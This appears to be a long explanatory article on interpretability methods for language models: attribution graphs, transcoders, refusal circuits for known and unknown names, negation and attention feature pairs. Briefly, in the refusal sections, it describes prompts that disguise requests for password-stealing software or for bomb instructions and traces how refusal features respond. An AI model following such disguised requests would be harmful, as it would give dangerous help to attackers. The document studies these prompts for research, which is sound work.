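Path length probably explains much of this gap. On a prompt about capital cities, the average path from a token to the output had 2.3 steps in the cross-layer graph and 3.7 in the per-layer graph. If about 80% of the input at each step comes from features and tokens, roughly 60% of the influence passes through 2.3 steps without going through an error node. At 78% per step, about 40% does so over 3.7 steps. The close match with 0.61 and 0.37 is partly luck, since these figures combine two different prompts, but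 the calculation shows how small errors add up over longer paths.

In the joint report introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, cross-layer transcoders also generally did better than per-layer ones on GPT-2, a small older model from OpenAI, even with the same number of parameters. The per-layer versions were not dramatically worse, though, and they are easier to train. One result in the report shows why accurate imitation should not be treated as the goal. When the researchers trained a set of per-layer transcoders further to match GPT-2's output, the imitation became more accurate, with a measure of the difference between the two outputs falling from 0.33 to 0.20. But the graphs explained slightly less, as the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705.

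On some prompts, error nodes dominate the graph. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model refused a request, written in scrambled capitals and misspelt words, for password-stealing software. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. Features related to refusal were active at the start of the answer, but the researchers could not trace what had activated them. The transcoder's training data probably included little text of this kind. This is a serious limitation for safety research, where unusual prompts are often the most interesting ones.

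### Grouping features into supernodes

Even a pruned graph often contains many features that do nearly the same thing. When the 18-layer model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", three features were active on the word "Digital", each responding to different spellings or contexts. For this prompt, only the word's initial D mattered, and all three features excited the same later features. Ameisen and colleagues therefore combined them into a supernode.

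The researchers group features into supernodes by hand. They may group features that are active in similar contexts, promote similar tokens or have similar edges. They generally want the members of a group to excite each other and to affect later nodes in the same direction. If one member instead excited a target by 4 and another inhibited it by 4, the edge from the group to that target would be close to zero, even though both members have strong effects. To calculate an edge between two supernodes, the researchers average the inputs that the target features receive from the source group, giving more weight to target features that receive more of their input from outside their own group.

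Researchers group features partly to compensate for features that are too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, so "say 'during'" can only be the label of a group. The method's weak point is that grouping requires judgement, so two researchers could group the same features differently and arrive at different diagrams. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic clustering, but no single method produced all the groupings they needed.

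The grouping also affects the published scores. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) reports that Neuronpedia calculates the completeness and replacement scores of a simplified graph by counting only the features the user has grouped. A low score can therefore mean that the user left features out rather than that the transcoder failed to find them.

### The Michael Jordan graph

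For example, the 18-layer model's graph for the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" has two main paths after pruning and grouping.

One path runs from the words "plays" and "sport" through groups of "sport" and "say a sport" features to the logits of several sports. The other begins with a group labelled "Michael Jordan and other celebrities", which excites the basketball features. These have positive edges to the "basketball" logit and negative edges to the "football" logit. Some groups, including the Michael Jordan features, also have direct edges to the "basketball" logit, which represent information that attention heads carry to the output without passing through a later MLP.

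The first path restricts the answer to sports and the second selects one. Suppose the "say a sport" features add 3 to the logits of both "basketball" and "football". This makes both more likely than non-sport words but leaves the odds between them unchanged. If the basketball features add 2 to "basketball" and subtract 1 from "football", the gap between the two becomes 3, and the odds are about 20 to 1 ($e^3$). Without the negative edge, the gap would be 2 and the odds about 7 to 1.

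A negative edge alone, however, does not show that a feature works against an answer. Adding the same number to every logit does not change any probability, so only differences between logits matter. If the basketball features added 4 to "basketball" and 1 to "football", the odds between the two sports would still be 20 to 1, but no edge would be negative. To make that judgment, a researcher should compare the feature's edges to several outputs.

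The groups are also more mixed than their labels suggest. The Michael Jordan group contains a layer 1 feature for the pair of tokens "Michael Jordan", features for the name Michael, features for other celebrities, and features that respond to several unrelated things, one of which is more active on the word "synergy" than on Michael Jordan. Ameisen and colleagues include such features if they have a relevant role on the prompt. This is reasonable for explaining one output, but the label may not fit the same features on another prompt. When they suppressed either the sport group or the Michael Jordan group, the answer changed substantially and the other group changed much less, as expected if the two groups affect the answer through parallel paths. The graph does not explain why attention moves information about Jordan to the end of the sentence, because it takes the attention patterns as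 given.

### Earlier ways of finding feature circuits

Ameisen and colleagues took the core of their edge calculation from earlier work on transcoders. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda trained a separate transcoder for each MLP. They defined the effect of one feature on a feature in a later layer at the same token as the source's activation multiplied by a dot product. Only the activation changes from one text to the next, whereas with SAEs the weight of a link across an MLP changes too. In a blind comparison of 50 random features of each kind from a small model, they judged 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features interpretable, so the simpler interactions did not seem to make the features harder to understand.

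To find a circuit, they started from one target feature and kept only the few sources that contributed most to it. They then repeated this for each of those sources, keeping only the strongest paths at each step, and merged the paths into one graph. This step-by-step search can discard a node with many weak paths to the target, even if those paths add up to a strong effect. The influence matrix avoids this by adding up all paths before any pruning. Ameisen and colleagues also added error nodes and features that write to several layers.

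*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) instead looks for circuits that explain a behaviour across many examples, using SAE features from the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream. The method works with pairs of contrasting inputs, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". The researchers choose a number that captures the behaviour, here the difference between the log probabilities of "are" and "is". A feature's indirect effect is how much this number would change if the feature took the value it has on the other input.

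Running the model once for every feature would take too long, so Marks and colleagues estimate the effect from the gradient, the rate at which the number changes when the feature changes slightly. The simplest estimate multiplies the gradient by the difference between the feature's two values. This can fail near a threshold. Suppose a feature has no effect up to a value of 3, and each unit above 3 raises the output by one. Raising the feature from 2 to 8 then raises the output by 5, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so the estimate is zero. Marks and colleagues get better estimates by averaging the gradient at ten points between the two values. Nine of the ten points lie above the threshold, so the average gradient is 0.9 and the estimate is $0.9 \times 6 = 5.4$.

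They keep nodes and edges whose average effect exceeds a chosen size in either direction, so features that work against the behaviour can stay in the circuit. The contrasting inputs also help with studying inhibition, because a feature that is inactive on one input but active on the other still gets a score. An attribution graph of the input where it is inactive would normally leave it out. However, researchers need to know in advance which behaviour they want to explain and which inputs would isolate it.

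Marks and colleagues tested their circuits on subject-verb agreement. They set everything outside the circuit to its average value and measured how much of the model's performance remained. In Pythia-70M, a very small research model, a feature circuit of about 100 nodes explained most of the performance, while a neuron circuit needed around 1,500 nodes to explain half. In the larger Gemma 2 2B, the corresponding numbers were 500 and 50,000. The advantage of features is smaller than it looks, because the feature circuits include error nodes, each of which contains a whole vector of unexplained activity. When the researchers removed the error nodes for the residual stream, performance fell severely. They also left the first third of each circuit out of the test, because features in early layers tend to respond to specific words that differ between the examples.

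One of the circuits that Marks and colleagues found explains how the models choose between "has" and "have" after "The girl that the teacher sees". Some features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural. Others detect where the phrase about the teacher begins and ends, and help carry the subject's number past it to the verb. A graph of a single sentence could not provide such a general finding, although the circuits they examined in detail accounted for only 21% of the models' performance. They also used feature circuits to remove an unwanted bias from a classifier.

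### Open tools

The circuit-tracer library lets outside researchers apply Ameisen and colleagues' method to open-weight models, which they could not do with Claude 3.5 Haiku because its weights are private. The library calculates the graph, prunes it, displays it in a browser and lets users change features to test their interpretation. Hanna and colleagues used it to reproduce several earlier findings in Gemma 2 2B, including features for Texas that link Dallas to Austin. Neuronpedia offers the same functions on a website that requires no programming, and users had generated more than 7,000 graphs there by August 2025.

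The newest version listed on Decode Research's *Releases* page for the library is 0.5.0, from 18 April 2026. It added support for Top-K transcoders, which keep only a fixed number of the most active features at each token. This further complicates inhibition. If the limit is 128, a feature stays at zero when 128 others are stronger, even if its preactivation is positive and no other feature has a negative edge to it.

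Version 0.4.0, from February 2026, lets researchers trace the difference between two logits instead of a single logit. In the Michael Jordan example, a feature that lowers the "football" logit would then count as supporting "basketball" over "football". A January release fixed a mistake that had made error nodes too large in graphs that used transcoders with an added linear connection. Graphs of Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 made with such transcoders before the fix therefore overstate how much of the computation is unexplained.

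PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page lists ready-made transcoders for Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B, Alibaba's Qwen-3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 models up to 27 billion. Not all of them support every function; in January 2026, Decode Research noted that only the smallest Gemma 3 models had the data needed to display graphs. Researchers can train their own cross-layer transcoders with *CLT-Forge*, an open library from Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026). They trained one with 65,536 features per layer for Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours on eight H100 chips. On this model and GPT-2, they report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95. These scores are higher than those in Ameisen and colleagues' example, but the models and prompts differ, so the scores do not show that the newer transcoders are better.

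The largest study with these tools so far, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026), examined Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. The models were given sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" because the word after it will be "accountant". In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were active before the model had produced either word, and they excited features that promote "an". Hanna and Ameisen used influence scores to find that more of the influence on the output tended to pass through features for the planned word when the models correctly chose "an" than when they answered incorrectly. The share was small even then, probably because many other features promote both "a" and "an" without helping to choose between them.

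All these graphs treat attention patterns as fixed. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University developed a newer type of graph that adds interpretable nodes for attention. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, users can now generate such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B.

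## Suppressing a default response or building a different one

When a model gives an unusual answer, other features may have inhibited the features behind its usual answer, or they may have excited those behind a different one. The output can look the same either way. To tell the two apart, researchers check whether the usual features became less active, which edges account for the change, and whether the usual features recover when they ablate the suspected source.

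In the best-documented example, Claude 3.5 Haiku by default declines to answer questions about people, and it answers when inhibition overrides that default.

### Declining by default

Lindsey and colleagues first gave the model the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", which contain an invented name, without formatting them as a conversation. The model continued with "Pickleball", a reasonable guess because the name of a sport usually follows such words in ordinary text. When asked in a conversation which sport Batkin plays, the model gives the apology described earlier. Fine-tuning, the later stage of training in which a model learns to act as an assistant, had taught it not to guess.

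The apology depends on a group of "can't answer" features, which are active when the assistant questions the premise of a request or explains that it lacks information. Features that respond to almost any human-assistant dialogue excite this group directly, so a conversation starts with some support for declining. "Unknown name" features add to that support. The words "Michael Batkin" and a general feature for first names both excite the "unknown name" features, which suggests that the model treats any name as unfamiliar unless other features inhibit that response.

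This kind of default is practical because a model could hardly learn a feature for each of the unlimited number of unfamiliar names. It can instead learn features for the names it knows, and those features can switch off the default response.

### How a familiar name overrides the default

Lindsey and colleagues then asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, and the model answered "Basketball". All the "can't answer" features from the Batkin prompt were inactive or less active than before. In the attribution graph, features for Michael Jordan excited "known answer" and "known entity" features, which in turn inhibited the "can't answer" features.

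The drop has two possible causes, because the "can't answer" features also lose the excitation that "unknown name" features would have provided. As an invented example of how to separate the two, suppose a "can't answer" feature has a threshold of 3 and receives the following inputs.

| Situation | Dialogue | Unknown name | Known answer | Preactivation | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin | +5 | +3 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
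| Jordan | +5 | 0 | −4 | 1 | 0 |
| Jordan, "known answer" ablated | +5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Jordan, "unknown name" forced on | +5 | +3 | −4 | 4 | 4 |

On the Jordan prompt, losing the excitation from "unknown name" lowers the feature's preactivation from 8 to 5, which is still above the threshold, so the inhibition is needed to make the feature inactive.

When Lindsey and colleagues activated the "known answer" and "known entity" features on the Batkin prompt, the model named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. When they inhibited the "known answer" features on the Jordan prompt, the model sometimes responded with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

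These outputs fit the circuit, but they would also fit a model in which "known answer" features promote answers directly without inhibiting the "can't answer" features. Another prompt provides better evidence, because the researchers measured the features that the circuit is supposed to inhibit as well as the output. When asked to name a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, the model replied that it could not do so with confidence. None of the "known answer" features were active. When the researchers activated them, the "can't answer" and "unknown name" features became less active and the model invented an answer. The effect grew as they increased the activation.

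### A wrong answer about a familiar researcher

The same circuit can explain a mistake the model made without any intervention. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not co-author.

Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features from the Jordan prompt were active, although more weakly, and they inhibited the "can't answer" and "unknown name" features. When Lindsey and colleagues substantially reduced the "known" features, the inhibited features became more active and the model eventually declined to answer. The name was familiar enough to override the default even though the model lacked the fact it needed. The "known" features therefore seem to track whether the subject is familiar, which is only a rough guide to whether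 the model can answer a particular question.

Errors like this may be hard to train away. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that models' internal states mainly reflect whether they are recalling knowledge, not whether the answer is true. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model to refuse 1,000 questions on which its wrong answers had drawn on what it knew about the subject, and to keep its answers to 1,000 questions it had answered correctly. It then refused only 33% of new questions of the first kind.

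### Results that did not fit the circuit

Activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan prompt was not enough to make the model decline, which is surprising if those features are an important source of excitation for "can't answer". The reason is unknown, but the invented example suggests one explanation. Forcing "unknown name" on brings the preactivation back to 4, but the "known answer" features are still active, so "can't answer" reaches only half its level on the Batkin prompt. That may be too weak to outweigh the features promoting "basketball".

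The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activations. This weakens the evidence, because a large enough change can push a model into states it never reaches on its own. If the circuit were complete, changes within the normal range should have been enough to switch the model between answering and declining. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the features and connections they found "capture only a part of the story".

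### Known and unknown names in other models

The Claude study built on *Do I Know This Entity?*, in which Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found similar features in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an item as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got them all wrong. They then looked for SAE features that were active on one group but not the other. The features that best separated the groups did so for all four types of item and were in the middle layers. One feature for unknown items was active on the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

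When the researchers steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B with the unknown-item feature, the model refused to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown items. It also refused a question about a famous basketball player. Steering with the known-item feature reduced refusals only slightly. Editing the model's weights so that nothing could write in the direction of the unknown-item feature reduced refusals substantially, which suggests that the model normally uses this direction.

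In Gemma, a single feature for unfamiliarity was enough to cause refusals, whereas the "unknown name" features in Claude were not. The two experiments used different interventions as well as different models. Ferrando and colleagues added a vector about twice as long as the residual stream, so their result does not show that the feature is enough at its natural strength. Part of the feature's effect also works through attention, which an attribution graph with fixed attention patterns cannot show.

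The SAEs were trained on the base version of Gemma, which had no assistant training, yet their features affected refusals in the chat version. Apparently, the base model could already distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and fine-tuning connected this distinction to declining to answer. The pickleball answer is consistent with this explanation.

A model can recognise an unfamiliar name without refusing to answer. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes a direction that perfectly separates invented places from real ones but lowers the logits of words that begin a refusal. When asked for the capital of "Norlandia", the model was about 99% likely to start by copying the name. Researchers therefore have to measure a feature's edges to find out which response it excites, because its label cannot show this.

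### Which response is the default depends on the model

In some models, answering is the default. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, tested Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B on 784 factual questions. The model answered 402 incorrectly and refused to answer 147. All the refusals were on questions about events after its training data ended, and they typically opened with "As of my knowledge cutoff".

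Kazei searched the 32,768 features of an SAE and found one that promotes this opening and was active on every refusal. The same search found no comparable feature for wrong answers. The features that best distinguished wrong answers concerned the topic or phrasing of the question. Kazei concludes that the model tries to answer by default and refuses only when it gets a specific signal, the reverse of Claude 3.5 Haiku. This evidence is somewhat indirect, because the SAE accounted for only about half the variance in the model's activity and could have missed a feature for wrong answers.

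The difference probably comes from training after the base model is complete. Meta's Llama 3.2 3B refused 97.5% of the questions about recent events that it failed to answer correctly. Meta has described a training stage that teaches Llama 3 models to refuse questions they would otherwise answer confidently but incorrectly. Kazei notes that the technical reports for Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing similar.

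Kazei's steering experiments also show why the first word of an answer is a poor measure of what happened inside a model. Steering Qwen towards refusal made it begin 97% of its previously wrong answers with refusal words, but only 30% became actual refusals. In the rest, Qwen usually went on to answer. Forcing it to begin with the same words, without changing any internal activity, had about the same effect.

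Post-training can create other defaults. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studied whether Gemma 3 27B can detect a vector that researchers have added to its residual stream, such as one representing bread. By default, "gate" features promote the answer "No". If the vector activates earlier features called "evidence carriers", these suppress the gates, and the model can report that it has detected something. Different concepts activate different evidence carriers, but these carriers act on a shared set of gates. This resembles the Jordan circuit, in which features for particular people lead to the suppression of a general response.

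The base version of Gemma lacks the circuit. It reported an added vector in 42.3% of trials without one, about as often as in trials with one. The fine-tuned version made no false reports in the standard test, but it missed most of the added vectors.

### Competition without evidence of inhibition

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. For each question, they subtracted the highest logit of any token that begins an expression of uncertainty from the highest logit of any other token. If this margin is positive, the model favours answering. They then calculated how much each attention head and MLP contributed to the margin.

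Contributions in favour of answering built up over roughly the first 80% of the layers, even on questions the models later declined. Contributions in favour of declining came mostly after that and were often too small to reverse the margin. On average, the models still favoured answering 27% of the unanswerable questions.

This looks like competition at the output. Suppose earlier layers contribute +6 to the margin and later layers contribute −4. The total is +2, so the model answers even if nothing has inhibited the components that favour declining. But the calculation cannot rule out inhibition. An earlier component could have reduced the later layers' contribution from −8 to −4, and the total would include only the −4.

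When Nguyen and colleagues multiplied the output of the components that favour declining by up to 3, the rate of unsupported answers fell from 29.6% to 19.7%, while needless refusals rose from 32.0% to 41.5%. Unexpectedly, removing the components labelled as favouring answers made the models switch from declining to answering far more often than the reverse (31.7% versus 3.4%). This may be because the researchers assigned the labels by comparing each component's contributions on answerable and unanswerable questions. A component that pushes towards answering by 3 on answerable questions and away from it by 1 on unanswerable ones would count as favouring answers, but removing it would make the model more likely to answer the unanswerable ones.

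### Finding features that inhibition has made inactive

Attribution graphs normally have no nodes for inactive features. In the Jordan circuit, the default graph therefore omits the "can't answer" features once they are fully suppressed. It can explain why the model answered "Basketball", but not why it did not decline.

The same problem arises when a feature is inactive because nothing excited it. In another experiment, Lindsey and colleagues hid the word "bomb" in the initial letters of other words and asked the model for instructions. The model wrote the word out before it began to refuse, and the graph did not show why it had not refused earlier. After comparing the prompt with a direct request, the researchers hypothesized that the model had not yet combined the word with the request for instructions. They activated a "make a bomb" feature at ten times its later level, which excited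 "harmful request" features and could make the model refuse immediately. This suggests that the "harmful request" features had been inactive because they lacked excitation, not because they were inhibited.

The most useful remedy so far is to compare pairs of prompts. Lindsey and colleagues found the "can't answer" features on the Batkin prompt, where they were active, and examined them on the Jordan prompt. The two questions differed only in the surname, so the cause was easier to find. If one had been a question and the other a request for a poem, hundreds of features would have differed for unrelated reasons. Researchers still have to guess in advance which contrast matters.

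Researchers can also add an inactive feature to the graph by hand if they suspect it is being inhibited. The feature still has a preactivation, so they can calculate its incoming edges in the usual way and see which sources are inhibiting it. This works well for a few features, but a graph that included all 30 million features of Claude 3.5 Haiku's transcoder would be unreadable. Because researchers have to choose which inactive features to add, they can only find inhibition they already suspect.

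Anthropic's researchers have suggested a more automatic method: looking for features that are "one ablation away" from being active. Researchers would ablate each active feature in turn and record which inactive features turn on. This may be feasible for short prompts. A 20-token prompt with 235 active features per token would require 4,700 ablations.

The method would miss a feature that several sources inhibit at once. Suppose the politeness feature has a threshold of 3 and receives +8 from excitation and −6 from each of two sarcasm features, for a preactivation of −4. Ablating either sarcasm feature raises the preactivation only to 2, so the politeness feature stays inactive and the search finds nothing. Ablating both would raise it to 8 and activate the feature. This could be a common problem, because models often have several features for one concept. Testing every pair of active features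 in the 20-token example would take about 11 million ablations.

*Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (Swain and Dutta, 2026) scores features partly by how strongly the input excites them and how strongly active features inhibit them. This helps to distinguish a suppressed feature from one that nothing excites. Looking for features that often occur together would not distinguish the two, because a feature that always silences another never appears alongside it.

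### How models process the word "not"

To complete the negated sentence "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", a model could promote animals in general and then suppress amphibians. Or it could construct a representation of "not an amphibian" that directly promotes alternatives such as mammals. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, found evidence of both mechanisms in Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with construction contributing more than suppression.

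A set of 162 questions, each written in four formats, gave 648 pairs of prompts with and without a negation. Six open-weight models preferred the correct answer on 92% to 97% of the ordinary prompts but on only 45% to 58% of the negated ones. For instance, they sometimes indicated that an animal that cannot fly is a bird. Yet in at least 95% of the pairs, adding the negation shifted the odds towards the correct answer. The models were processing the negation, but its effect was often too small to change which answer they preferred.

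To find out why, Zhou and colleagues blocked attention in the later layers, so that the final position could no longer collect information from most of the prompt. Accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50.5% to 67.8% in Llama and from 45.2% to 65.9% in Mistral. These gains are slightly inflated because the researchers report the best result over all possible starting layers, but the pattern held in all six models. Attention in these layers had been promoting words associated with the negated concept, such as "frog" after "not an amphibian". The wrong answers therefore came largely from this shortcut competing with a working mechanism for negation.

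To look for that mechanism, the researchers then blocked attention in Llama. Blocking it around layer 14 sharply reduced accuracy on negated prompts, which suggests that these layers carry the information about negation to the final position. To identify this information, the researchers calculated which tokens the attention output at each of several middle layers would promote or suppress if converted straight into logits. A language model judged whether the ten most promoted and ten most suppressed tokens were relevant.

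In more than 80% of the examples, at least one layer promoted a token related to the negated phrase as a whole, such as "solid" for "not gas" or "America" for "not in Asia". In just over 30%, a layer suppressed a token related to the concept being negated, such as "Europeans" for "not in Europe". Both effects were most common at layer 14.

The difference supports construction as the main mechanism, but the two percentages don't directly measure strength. Each is the share of examples with at least one relevant token, regardless of how much that token's logit changed. The test for construction is also easier to pass, because far more words fit "not in Asia" than "in Asia".

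Limited evidence from individual features suggests the same thing. Zhou and colleagues examined about 50 SAE features for each of 20 prompts in Llama and found 13 interpretable features, across 8 of the prompts, that promoted the right kind of answer. For a prompt about operating systems that are not open source, for example, one feature promoted "Windows". The tokens these features suppressed were mostly uninterpretable.

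Suppression here means lowering a token's logit, so the study does not show whether a feature for gases becomes less active after the word "not".

### A persona that excites "I don't know"

Claude 3.5 Haiku can also decline questions it can otherwise answer correctly. In a short case study in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Isaac Kauvar told the model that it was a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27. It responded, "I don't know! That sounds like a big math problem for grown-ups." It gave the correct answer, 3√3, when it was assigned no role or the role of a graduate student.

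In the attribution graph, the words "preschool student" excited features for young children, which excited features for role-playing as a child. The role-playing features excited features for "I don't know". Unlike in the Batkin case, the model's default was to answer, and the role strengthened the competing "I don't know" response.

A feature for hard problems also contributed to the response. It was active in the graduate student version as well, where the model still answered, so it cannot be enough on its own. When Kauvar asked for the square root of 25 instead, the feature was inactive and the "preschooler" gave the answer. Activating the feature on that prompt made "I don't know" more likely.

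Simple addition could produce this pattern without any inhibition. Suppose the "I don't know" feature has a threshold of 3, and the role and the difficulty feature each contribute 2. Neither reaches the threshold alone, but together they contribute 4.

But the role might also inhibit features that lead to 3√3, and the graph would not show those features if they were inactive. Checking this would require comparing their activity in the preschool and graduate student versions. If they were equally active in both, the "I don't know" response must have prevailed through competition. Anthropic presents the study as preliminary, and it covers only a few prompts.

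### Evidence that would show sarcasm inhibiting politeness

To test whether sarcasm inhibits politeness, researchers could give a model the same courteous request twice, once with an instruction to reply sarcastically and once without. If the sarcastic reply is less polite, there are three main explanations, and each predicts different measurements.

| Measurement on the sarcastic prompt | Inhibition | Missing excitation | Competition at the output |
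|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness activation, compared with the other prompt | Lower | Lower | Unchanged |
| Politeness feature's positive inputs | Enough to activate it | Too weak to activate it | Enough to activate it |
| Edge from sarcasm to politeness | Strongly negative | Close to zero | Close to zero |
| Politeness preactivation after ablating sarcasm | Rises | Unchanged | Unchanged |

No single row is sufficient. For example, ablating a sarcasm feature could raise a politeness feature's activation through a third feature, so researchers also need to measure the direct edge between the two. If the politeness feature were inactive, they would have to add it to the graph by hand. Since models have several sarcasm features, researchers may also need to ablate them as a group.

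The size of the change is a stricter test. With the weight of −1.5 from the earlier example, reducing sarcasm's activation from 4 to 3 should raise politeness's preactivation by about 1.5. An effect that appears only when researchers push sarcasm far beyond its normal range would be much weaker evidence, as in the Batkin experiments.

Researchers also need to compare the result with the effect of changing other features. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* reports that suppressing random features, matched to the intended ones in number and layer, removed the original answer in 74% to 88% of cases in most subject areas. Suppressing these random features almost never produced the intended alternative. A polite phrase is therefore easy to remove, and its disappearance is weak evidence of inhibition. Stronger evidence would be that ablating the sarcasm feature activates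 the politeness feature while ablating similar features does not.

*DifFRACT* (2026) found a close parallel in an image generator, where a feature in the graph for a cat suppresses dog features. To switch from one concept to another, the researchers had to change both the existing concept and the feature suppressing the alternative. If sarcasm similarly inhibits politeness, exciting politeness should be harder while sarcasm is active.

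Showing that the sarcasm feature clearly inhibits the politeness feature would not prove that this inhibition explains the model's tone. To test that, researchers would need to restore the politeness feature to its normal level while leaving sarcasm active. If polite phrasing returned, the loss of the politeness feature was probably responsible for the tone. If the reply stayed rude, sarcasm must also affect the wording in some other way.

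## How pairs of features steer attention

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph for this prompt has a strong direct edge from features on "Sally" in the prompt to the output logit for "Sally", so attention heads must have copied the name from its earlier mention. But the graph is computed with attention patterns held fixed, so it does not show why the heads attended to "Sally" instead of "visiting" or "sad", which is most of what needs explaining.

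Kamath and colleagues add the missing information by splitting each attention score into contributions from pairs of features and calculating how much each attention head contributed to each edge in the graph.

### Splitting an attention score into feature pairs

At each token, an attention head calculates how much information to take from that position and from each earlier one. The position that receives the information is the query, and each position that could supply it is a key. The head multiplies the residual stream at the query position, $x_q$, by a matrix $W_Q$ and the stream at the key position, $x_k$, by a matrix $W_K$. The dot product of the two results is the attention score. Leaving out normalisation and a constant scale factor,

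$$S = (W_Q x_q)\cdot(W_K x_k) = x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K.$$

The head then converts the scores for all positions into attention weights that add up to 1. It uses softmax, the same function that converts logits into probabilities.

An SAE rewrites each of the two vectors as a sum of active features, a constant $c$ (the bias) and an error $r$. Substituting these sums into the formula gives

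$$S = \Big(\sum_i a_i d_i + c + r_q\Big)^{\top} W_{QK}\, \Big(\sum_j a_j d_j + c + r_k\Big),$$

where $i$ runs over the features active at the query position and $j$ over those active at the key position. Multiplying out the brackets produces one term for each combination of a query-side part and a key-side part. The term for a pair of features is

$$a_i\, a_j\, (d_i^\top W_{QK}\, d_j).$$

The other terms involve the bias or the errors, and all the terms add up exactly to the score. Kamath and colleagues call this decomposition QK attribution. If a key feature's term with the query-side bias is positive, the feature attracts some attention from every query position, whatever the text there.

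A pair's contribution depends on the activations of both features, whereas an ordinary edge depends on one activation. The contribution is zero if either feature is inactive, and it quadruples if both activations double. Its sign depends on the head's matrix, so the same two features can raise the attention score in one head and lower it in another.

Suppose a model is about to reply to a courteous request, and one of its attention heads compares the start of the reply (the query) with the word "kindly" in the request (the key). Two features are active at each position.

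| Query feature | Key feature: courteous request (activation 3) | Key feature: user instruction (activation 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Start of reply (activation 2) | 2 × 3 × 0.5 = +3 | 2 × 2 × 0.25 = +1 |
| Sarcasm (activation 4) | 4 × 3 × (−0.25) = −3 | 4 × 2 × 0.125 = +1 |

The four pairs add up to 2. If the bias and error terms add 1, the score is 3. Without the sarcasm feature, the bottom row would be zero and the score would be 5. Suppose the only other position has a score of 3 in both cases. The sarcasm feature then lowers the attention weight on "kindly" from 88% to 50%.

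This could turn off a politeness feature. If that feature has a threshold of 3 and the head would contribute +5 to it at full attention, the feature receives 4.4 without sarcasm and only 2.5 with it. An ordinary attribution graph would contain no negative edge from sarcasm to politeness, so the politeness feature would seem to lack excitation. Ablating sarcasm would reveal the inhibition only if researchers let the model recalculate its attention instead of freezing the attention pattern.

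Many current models also use rotary position embeddings, which rotate the query and key vectors by angles that depend on the tokens' positions. The formula then needs an additional rotation, and the strength of a feature pair varies with the distance between the two tokens.

### Measuring how much each head contributes to an edge

Explaining a head's attention is useful only if the head matters for the behaviour being studied. Kamath and colleagues therefore calculate head loadings, which measure how much each head contributes to an edge.

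This is impractical in a graph made with transcoders, because a signal can pass through a chain of heads between two features. In a model with 32 heads per layer, a signal can go through any one head or bypass attention at each layer, so there are 33³, or 35,937, possible routes across three layers. Each further layer multiplies the number by 33. Cross-layer transcoders have the same problem.

Kamath and colleagues avoid it by training an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between features in adjacent layers. No edge can then involve more than one head in a row, although several heads can still contribute in parallel. The part of an edge that passes through attention is

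$$\sum_h a_s\, a_t\, (v_t^\top O_h V_h\, v_s)\; \alpha_h(p_s, p_t).$$

Here $v_s$ and $v_t$ are the decoder vectors of the source and target features, and $\alpha_h(p_s, p_t)$ is the weight with which head $h$ attends from the target's position to the source's. The matrices $V_h$ and $O_h$ determine what information the head copies and how the head transforms it. Each term in the sum is one head loading. If two heads contribute 6 and 2, for instance, the first accounts for three-quarters of the attention part of the edge.

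However, this approach puts the original MLPs back in the graph. Unlike transcoders, SAEs do not make the effects that pass through MLPs linear, so researchers have to estimate these effects from gradients. The estimates may be hard to interpret or may hold only for inputs very similar to the prompt. Kamath and colleagues also tried two alternatives: SAEs on the output of each attention layer, and multi-token transcoders, which replace attention layers with features that draw on several tokens. In both, errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the results.

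### How the model finds "Sally"

The Aunt Sally prompt is an example of induction, in which a model repeats a pattern from earlier in the text. The model first has to record that "Sally" came after "Aunt". A small group of heads attends from "Sally" to the token before it and activates a feature meaning roughly "the last token was Aunt". These heads' attention scores come mainly from "first name" features on the query side paired with features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." on the key side.

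When the model reaches the second "Aunt", a small set of heads attends to "Sally" and copies the name. Some feature pairs raise these heads' attention scores for any name, and others raise them for the names of aunts and uncles.

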